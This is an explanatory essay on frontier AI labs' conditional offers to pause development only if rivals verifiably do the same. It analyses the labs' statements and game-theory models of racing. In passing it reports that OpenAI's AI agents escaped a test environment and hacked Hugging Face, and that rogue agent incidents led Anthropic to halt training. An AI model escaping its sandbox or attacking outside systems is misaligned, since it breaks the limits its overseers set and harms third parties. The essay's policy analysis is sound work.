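# The assurance problem in AI labs' insistence on coordinated rather than unilateral pauses

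## What does it mean to pause only if others do?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have said they would slow down or stop if their rivals did the same. As of December 2026, none has stopped. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made the plainest offer in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which said it expected to slow or temporarily pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The following week OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for an international body that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace over nine hours one Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes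 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleading for strict limits on one day at the end of November.

The companies may be sincere in these offers even though they have not paused. Each may prefer a joint pause to a race but keep going because it cannot tell whether the others would stop. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which every party would cooperate if it were sure the others would, but none is sure. However, an offer to stop "if the others do" also commits a company to little when nobody can meet the condition, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the offer is sincere.

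### What a pause could cover

A frontier lab is a company developing AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Meta and regulators have typically used "frontier" to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable ones, according to Axios's *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Where that line falls determines which labs count as "the others". Fortune (2026) took Anthropic to mean OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, all American, but Anthropic itself wrote of labs "in multiple countries". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that both the United States and China would have to take part.

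A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable models. Promises to pause can be very different, because a lab can halt at any of several stages in a new model's development.

A lab first trains a model by running an enormous calculation on its compute (chips and processing capacity), which gives the model its abilities. Both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted training in the summer of 2026. According to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI stopped for two weeks after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Such halts can be narrower still. Axios (2026) reported in August that OpenAI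 had paused parts of the development of its Astra model while still planning to release it.

Once a model works, the lab's own staff use it, often well before the public can. This internal use once had little effect on the speed of progress, but it now has a large effect because staff use each model to help build the next one. Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. A lab that held back every release but let its engineers keep using its newest model could continue improving its systems out of public view. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a pause at this stage, in which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop another.

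Release is the stage that outsiders see. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some releases or given models to selected partners first, but Axios added in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "neither is stopping". Outsiders therefore learn little from a lab's statement that it "would pause" until the lab names the stages it means.

Pacing, a weaker idea than a pause, means slowing the rate at which models become more capable without halting development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Under this proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anyone checking on a rival could treat any large training run as a breach of a full halt to training, but under pacing the run may be legitimate, and the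 dispute would be over whether it came too soon.

The labs have moved towards milder language. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. By November, Amodei (2026) was arguing for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". So "the labs say they would stop" fairly summarises some statements but overstates others.

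### Alone, together, or on a condition

In a unilateral pause, one lab stops regardless of what the others do, while in a coordinated pause, several labs, possibly in several countries, stop on the same terms. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes one version, in which developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to decide when to halt.

A lab that makes a conditional pledge says it will pause if certain others also pause, but it changes nothing when it makes the pledge. To judge the pledge, a rival has to know which companies must stop, what they must stop doing, and what would count as proof. Anthropic wrote that it expected to pause if others verifiably did so, with the further condition that systems for verification existed. Verification here means establishing, to a standard that rivals accept, that a party is keeping an agreement.

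A pledge to pause only if others do is easy to confuse with promises that have other conditions. OpenAI's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that rivals the best people at almost any task) before OpenAI does. That promise takes effect when a rival gets ahead, not when rivals pause. Amodei has also written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That condition depends on the company's own judgement, not on what its competitors do.

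The training halts of summer 2026 were small unilateral pauses. Each lab stopped part of its work for a few weeks because something had gone wrong in its own systems. The halts show that a frontier lab can stop some things alone, but the labs say they cannot usefully stop alone for long enough, and across enough of their work, to hold back the frontier as a whole.

### Why labs fear stopping alone

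The July statement's signatories described each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The pressure has several sources.

The most obvious risk of pausing alone is that a rival takes the lead. If one lab stops for six months and its competitors do not, their models improve while its own do not, and customers who want the best model have a reason to switch. Revenue then goes to the competitors, who can spend it on more compute. A long halt would also be awkward to explain to investors, particularly for companies about to sell shares to the public. Fortune noted in June 2026 that Anthropic had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation of $965 billion, and that three of the main labs had listings in prospect.

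A lab that pauses may also lose researchers who want to work on the most capable models, and they would take their knowledge to a competitor. Losing staff is less certain than losing position. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, so a lab that paused for good reasons might attract some people even as it lost others.

The remaining fear is about who would lead after a pause. Anthropic warned that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals will think its lead does some good, since a leader can set safety practices that others copy. Amodei makes this argument about Anthropic, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that American labs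 and policymakers also worry that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone.

Lost revenue would hurt the company, which could in principle accept that loss for the public good. The other fear is that a careless lab would take the lead and leave the public worse off. Much of the case for waiting for others rests on this second fear, because it makes refusing to pause alone a moral decision rather than a commercial one.

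### The coordination reply

When critics ask why a lab that favours a pause does not simply begin one, its defenders can answer that only a coordinated pause would help. This is the coordination reply. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A pause is worth having because it gives safety research, security and public decision-making time to catch up with the most capable models.
2. If one lab stops while the others continue, the frontier keeps moving, so society gains little of that time.
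3. The lone pause may even do harm, because the lead may pass to a less careful developer.
4. If all the leading labs stopped, and each could check on the rest, society would gain the time.
5. The labs cannot yet enter such a pause, because the means of checking do not exist.

The conclusion is that a lab may favour a pause and still be justified in carrying on until a coordinated one becomes available.

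Anthropic's June essay makes most of this argument, but it states the second step more mildly than the reply sometimes requires. The company wrote that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", because it would change who is in front without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That wording still allows that a unilateral pause would accomplish something.

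The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. The claims that rivals would overtake a lab that stopped, and that they would be less careful, are predictions about how particular companies would behave. The fifth step describes current conditions, which the labs, among others, could change. None of the five steps covers what a lab should do while it waits.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

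People were making this argument before the labs had offered anything. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI lab in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

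*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the Future of Life Institute wanted to halt only the largest training runs, leaving other research and existing products alone. It suggests the amount of computation in a training run as a workable measure of a model's power. The letter called for tracking large pools of compute, but it contained no procedure for one lab to verify that another had stopped.

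Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, according to Fortune (2023). The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Some early signatures were false because people added others' names before the institute tightened its checks.

No lab paused, and the institute later wrote in its *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's June essay that the letter "was not heeded." Six months after the letter, Axios described the work as "still charging ahead", although the letter had helped make fears about advanced AI respectable and had added to the pressure on governments.

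Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave an early form of the coordination reply within days of the letter. When an interviewer asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He added that he saw no effective way to do it without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). The institute similarly believed that the labs would like a pause but felt pressure to keep training, and it hoped that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

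Looking back in 2026, Amodei objected for a different reason, writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The labs could therefore have done little with the extra months. On that view, even a perfectly coordinated pause would have been a mistake. Nobody had built anything that would have tested the labs' willingness to pause, so the episode cannot show whether they were willing but lacked assurance that others would stop too, as the institute supposed, or simply did not want to stop.

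### Three questions that people run together

Pichai and Amodei were answering different questions, and people arguing about an AI pause often confuse them. Amodei was asking whether a pause is desirable, which depends on how dangerous the models are, what researchers could do with the time, and what the public would lose by waiting for the benefits of AI.

Pichai was closer to asking whether one lab should pause alone. Someone who thinks a joint pause is desirable can still say no to this, for the reasons in the coordination reply. Others may say yes because they think a lab should not build what it believes to be dangerous, whatever its rivals do.

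A third question, which does not depend on the other two, is whether labs that favour a joint pause are helping to make one possible. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July 2026 statement, wrote that he did not know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI development, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for doing so. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that the statement's wording allowed for this position, since people could sign it without believing that the time to slow down had come.

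The assurance problem bears most directly on this last question. If labs don't pause only because they cannot be sure the others will too, they need a way to get that assurance before they can join the pause they say they would join. Whether they are helping to create one depends on what they have built, paid for and agreed to let others inspect.

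## What have the labs said they would do?

Since 2018, the frontier labs and their leaders have made about a dozen public statements on slowing down or stopping, and the oldest are the firmest. In the early statements, companies promised to act on their own judgement. In 2026, they mostly described what they would expect or like to see if others acted too.

A rival deciding whether to stop needs to distinguish a promise to pause from an expectation of pausing or a statement that a pause would be good for the world. A company that promises to pause and then carries on has broken its word. One that only expects to pause has made a forecast about itself, which may turn out wrong, and one that calls a pause good for the world hasn't said what it will do. The rival would also want to know who else has to join, what would count as proof, which events would start and end the pause, and who would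 settle a dispute.

### The early promises

In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing" with a careful rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It suggested that the promise could take effect when the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and cared enough about safety. The promise also wouldn't lead anyone to pause, because the rival would continue its work with OpenAI's help.

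Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came much closer to promising a pause. It sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model's abilities ran ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release until the safeguards caught up. The policy therefore specified what would start a pause and what would end it, but left Anthropic to judge whether those conditions were met. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, except that Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up its AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

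Sixteen companies made a looser promise at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, so the promise covered companies that have since said much less about pausing. But each company would set its own thresholds, so one could halt at a point where another saw no reason to.

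### How stopping came to depend on others

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Hassabis said he thought so. The question was hypothetical, and he offered no terms. His answer is still relevant, because the labs face an assurance problem only if their leaders would rather stop together than race.

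The following month Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone. The third version of its scaling policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors went ahead. The company also cited the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate that had turned against regulation. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

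Kaplan's reason sums up the coordination reply. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop if its own safeguards fell short, and a competitor's progress would not normally have released it from that promise. Under the 2026 policy, a competitor catching up could release it. The change made the policy more realistic about competition, but it also removed the only detailed promise to pause that did not depend on anyone else's actions.

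### What Anthropic wrote in June

Four months later, Anthropic published its offer to pause with others. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the essay for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. They wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on two conditions. First, systems would have to exist that let developers around the world verify that the others have stopped or slowed, and that prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. Second, other developers "at or near the frontier" would also have to slow or pause verifiably.

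"We expect that we would" is weaker than "we will", though there are respectable reasons for the weaker wording. A company cannot know in June 2026 what terms a future agreement would contain, and it would be rash to promise to join any verified pause, however badly designed. But a company with no intention of pausing could have written the same sentence without giving anything up, so a rival learns little from it about whether Anthropic intends to pause.

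The "or" weakens the offer further, because Anthropic could honour it by slowing down a little while others did the same, without halting a training run. News reports that Anthropic "would pause" therefore gave only the stronger of the two options the company had left open.

In the same passage, Anthropic used firmer language about helping to build the systems that a credible pause would need than about pausing. It said the institute "will conduct research" and take action to help build these systems, and that it would organise discussions with other AI companies, policymakers and researchers in the coming months. Outsiders can test the company's sincerity by checking this work now, whereas the occasion for a pause may never arise.

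Anthropic asked for several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop "under the same conditions", so an agreement among American companies alone would not be enough. It also wanted each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped, which is a high standard of proof. The company added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who ...", but it did not propose answers to any of these questions. One lab cannot set these terms for the others, though Anthropic could have published the terms it would accept, so that rivals could agree to them or reject them.

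### OpenAI's answer

When OpenAI asked for an international body the following week, it held that governments should decide whether to slow down. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee, restated the company's position in July in a comment that the blog thezvi reprinted. He said the public should set the pace of progress democratically, rather than individual labs.

OpenAI did not say what it would do if Anthropic and Google verifiably paused, so its answer gave Anthropic no assurance. The answer expressed a wish about who should decide, and it added governments to the list of parties that would have to act first. There is a good case for giving governments a role, since the public has a stake in the pace of AI and did not choose the people who run the labs.

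### The July letter

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement, published on 28 July 2026, said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. It said society "may need the option to buy time", but "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

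By the time thezvi wrote about it the next day, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed. They included Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. thezvi found one company conspicuously missing, Musk's xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX.

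Support was uneven among the companies whose staff did sign. Andrew Trask, who compared the names with staff numbers on LinkedIn, counted 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and DeepMind (1.9%). Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than others. The figures are rough, but support seems to have been broadest at Anthropic, which was already arguing for the idea.

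The signatories also disagreed about what the tools were for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depended on slowing down together. A colleague who signs as viemccoy wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. All three could sign because the request was only for the ability to slow down. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone wants the option of a coordinated slowdown, but only weakly suggests they would use it.

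Two of the companies endorsed the letter in their own names. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company said what it would do once the tools existed.

### One Saturday in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and argued that the slowdown should begin: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an incident he thought every frontier company should treat as its own.

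He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access close to an employee's, a continuing view of how it trains and safeguards its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

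Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei presented the rest as goals that depended on the industry or governments. He called the evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter essay *AI: Pacing 2.0*, recalls that Amodei suggested limiting the pace either by capping the compute that labs use to improve capabilities or by blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. Amodei did not choose between the two in September.

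In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that the American lead over China would limit how far democracies could slow down, and that if they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed "will pull ahead". This limit works as an exit condition, because the slowdown would have to end once the lead was gone. Anthropic's February policy applies the same logic to a company's lead over its rivals. In both cases, the party in front can use its lead for safety but should not fall behind.

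ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out several levels of ambition that Amodei described for an agreement with China. The easiest to agree would be a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The levels do not include a full halt.

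The other leaders' endorsements that day were brief. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which was new for xAI, although Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details still needed work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific. He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", called the evaluators a great idea and added "we will do the same." *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces his post in full.

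That last phrase is a promise, but it covers only the evaluators. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the general idea of a slowdown but did not commit their companies to anything a rival could later check. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. This is hard to reconcile with the company's position in June and July that individual labs should not set the pace. If a lab can act on safety without waiting, someone has to explain which parts of slowing down count as safety work and which must wait for a government.

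### The November proposals

By the end of November Amodei had turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He still rejected a pause, but he was more precise about what would hold a lab back. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before building on a new model only if it were significantly more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The government could also block a release, or even training inside a company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Officials would have to follow a defined process to avoid arbitrary decisions.

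Amodei now preferred capability thresholds to compute caps for setting the pace. Parekh points out that the combination comes close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if it posed no imminent danger. The company would then have to pause even if its rivals did not. Amodei's essay rejects pausing, but it gives the fullest account by any lab leader in 2026 of what would trigger a pause and who would make that judgement.

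In June Anthropic wanted labs in several countries to stop on the same terms. The November proposals required fewer parties to join, since they would bind frontier companies through national or state law while talks with China ran in parallel. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replied to the worry about China that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese AI and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland infers that Amodei believes a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, though he notes that Amodei never quite says so. Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

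Anthropic also promised, without requiring other labs to do the same, to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, a delay that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The effect would be modest. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait maintained throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the proposed 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

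OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's. In Parekh's account, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they did not specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement. In June OpenAI had wanted an international body to coordinate any slowdown, and it is not clear from Parekh's account who would now set or police the limits.

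### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

The other leading developers have said much less. Zhao and several senior colleagues at Meta signed the July letter, but thezvi lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsing it as companies, and the leaders whose endorsements Berkowitz recorded in September include nobody from Meta. A rival could not tell from Musk's three-word post what xAI would stop doing.

Berkowitz also observed that nothing similar was happening in China. At least one Chinese developer, Zhipu, had accepted the idea of stopping at a risk threshold when it signed in Seoul, but its promise covered its own models and did not include a joint pause. This gap matters most for Anthropic's June offer, because its condition requires labs in several countries. The main statements of 2026 all came from people at American companies or at Google DeepMind, which has an American owner.

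### The statements side by side

| Statement | Promise, expectation or wish | Who must join | What counts as verified | Trigger, exit and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Promise to help a rival | One careful rival near its goal | Not stated | Sample trigger; no exit; OpenAI judges |
| Anthropic scaling policy, 2023 | Promise to pause | Nobody else | Anthropic's own tests | Trigger and exit named; Anthropic judges |
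| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promise not to develop or deploy | Nobody else | Left to each company | Each company sets its thresholds |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Support in principle | Every company and country | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic scaling policy, 2026 | Narrower promise to delay | Nobody, but only if Anthropic leads | Anthropic's own assessment | Trigger is a lead plus serious risk; Anthropic judges |
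| Anthropic, June 2026 | Expectation | Frontier labs in several countries | Each lab can verify that the others stopped | Calls all three necessary, names none |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Wish | Governments | Not stated | An international body would coordinate |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Request | The US government and partners abroad | Tools still to come | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Promise on evaluators, wish on pacing | Labs in democracies, then China | Embedded evaluators | Lead over China caps the slowdown; no judge |
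| Altman, Musk and Hassabis, September 2026 | Altman promises evaluators; otherwise agreement | Not stated | Evaluators, in Altman's case | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Proposal for a law, promise of a 14-day wait | Frontier companies, by law | Evaluators and licensed testers | Thresholds and waiting period; an agency judges |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Wish | Labs in general | Not stated | Limits rise with proven safeguards; no judge |

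Only Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would judge whether those conditions were met, and Anthropic has withdrawn it. None of the statements that make a pause depend on other labs lists the companies that would have to join, so a lab that wanted to accept one of these offers would first have to ask who else needed to agree and what they would all have to stop.

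### Do Anthropic's June and November positions fit together?

In June Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if others verifiably did. In November its chief executive wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". In an earlier interview he had called a pause impossible, because America's adversaries would keep building and trillions of dollars of capital stood against even a slight slowdown.

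"Infeasible" is consistent with the June essay. Anthropic made its offer conditional on verification systems that did not exist, and a company can expect to join a pause if certain conditions are met while doubting that anyone will meet them soon. But if Amodei thinks a joint pause cannot happen, Anthropic has said what it would do in a situation that its chief executive does not expect to arise.

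"Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with the June offer, because a pause could become feasible and still be a bad idea. Amodei gave three reasons for his view: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. A verified pause that included China would remove the first worry, so that reason is compatible with the offer, but the other two would remain. Even a perfectly verified pause would delay cures and economic growth, and it would be less useful if careful work can make AI safe while development continues. Someone who gave those two reasons enough weight would decline a coordinated pause even if they were fully assured that everyone else would comply.

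Amodei may have meant a long or permanent halt, since he put "stopping" and "pausing" together, whereas the June essay describes a temporary one. Favaro and Clark were also writing for the company's institute, while Amodei published on his personal site, though he used "we" for Anthropic in both of his essays. Neither difference establishes that he would welcome a temporary, verified pause, and he did not say that he would.

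The two statements are compatible if Anthropic's settled preference is to slow down, with or without a pause. The June wording, "slow down or temporarily pause", allows this, and Amodei has argued for slowing in both essays. On that reading, Anthropic's position is weaker than its most quoted sentence suggests. It would slow its work alongside others but might never want to halt. If a rival stopped training altogether in the hope that Anthropic would follow, Anthropic might only slow down.

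In the same November sentence, Amodei promises that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could not tell when the company ought to have acted on such a belief. Still, the promise implies that Amodei was calling a halt by the whole field "infeasible", since he evidently thinks Anthropic could stop by itself. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation in February that stopping while others went ahead would help nobody. If AI proved impossible to build safely, competitors would presumably still be going ahead, yet Anthropic says it would stop anyway.

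## Why might labs that all want a pause never start one?

Even if every leading lab is sincere about joining a verified pause, each may doubt the others enough to think stopping is a bad bet. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much doubt is enough to keep them all racing.

### Two games with the same bad ending

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Two labs are in the same position if each would rather race than pause, whatever its rival does. Racing keeps a lab level with a rival that races and puts it ahead of one that pauses, so both race, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race.

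The assurance game, often called the stag hunt, can end just as badly for a different reason. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter who is sure of the other's help goes for the stag, while one who has doubts settles for a hare. Both may therefore hunt hares even though each would gladly have joined the other in hunting the stag.

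The economist Amartya Sen drew this distinction in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), a paper on how much a society should save for the future. His "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. His "assurance problem" is the same except that each player's best choice is to cooperate if all the others do. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) explains that universal defection is stable in both games, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. But in the assurance problem, universal cooperation is stable too.

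If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone cannot start a pause. A lab would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, so something has to change what it gains by racing, such as a penalty or a good chance that the others will catch it and respond. In an assurance game, each lab wants to stop once it has good enough evidence that the others will, so trust is enough without penalties.

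In July 2026 Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer slowing down together while any lab that slowed alone risked defeat. Both of those things are also true in a stag hunt, or assurance game. The difference is that a lab in an assurance game would stop if it were certain that all its rivals had stopped, while a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going. Anthropic's June essay and Hassabis's answer at Davos both imply that their labs would stop, which would make this an assurance game. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to make the same claim.

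Some researchers think that countries, at least, are in an assurance game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state should prefer to hold back if the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion using a table of payoffs, where mutual restraint is worth 5 to each side, racing alone is worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. These numbers are judgements, and the conclusion depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. That assumption is more plausible for a government, which has a whole population to protect, than for a company, whose shareholders would collect most of the profit from a lead and bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

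### What the models of an AI race assume

An early and influential model is close to a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability and chooses how much care to take, from none (0) to complete (1). Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance that the winner's AI works safely equals the care the winner took. If the AI isn't safe, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

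How much care teams take depends on the number of teams, n, their enmity, e, and how much ability matters compared with reducing care, μ. Enmity runs from 0, if a team does not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's ability, including its own, a team taking care s that reduces it by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, but the reduction also adds ε/n to the team's own risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when care equals μ/(en), and teams take full care if that figure is 1 or more.

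With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, two teams each take half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they take full care and the risk disappears. In the risky cases, a mutual promise to take full care would not last, because each team would gain by taking slightly less care once the others had kept the promise.

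Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the two-team case above, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if both teams know each other's abilities, because teams that can see they are closely matched take less care over safety. The teams in the model learn how strong their rivals are and have no agreement to check, so the result doesn't show that labs shouldn't inspect one another to verify a pause. An inspector could assure rivals that a lab had stopped training without revealing how good its models were, and therefore how close the race was.

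The 2013 model never treats a disaster as worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of two states, each of which chooses between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states think losing control of AI would do little harm compared with losing the race, both race, especially if they are nearly level. When they think it would do great harm by comparison, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these extremes, some conditions produce a stag hunt, while in others the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. So the labs could be playing different games at different times, depending on how dangerous they think their work is and how close they are in the race.

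In response to Amodei's September essay, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses a speed of development, from a complete stop to a flat-out race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms cannot sustain pacing when this risk is low, but when it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, which is the assurance problem again. In one of the paper's moderate-risk examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.340 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.345 from racing on. By the paper's formula, two evenly matched firms that paced together would earn 0.40 each. A loss of about 1.5% from slowing down alone is therefore enough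 to keep both firms from a gain of about 16%.

When the risk of disaster is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. The leader sets the level of danger and would lose its own future profits in a disaster. Real labs face more than one rival and may not see the risk clearly. Still, the claim that a lab would lose too much by slowing down alone depends on the risk being low or moderate, and several people who make that claim also describe the risk as very high.

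### A worked example

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out a simple way to calculate how much trust a company needs. All three worked at OpenAI, and they were writing about whether companies would take enough care with their systems, not about pauses. A company should cooperate if its expected payoff from cooperating, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate, is higher than its expected payoff from defecting. It follows that a company has more reason to cooperate when:

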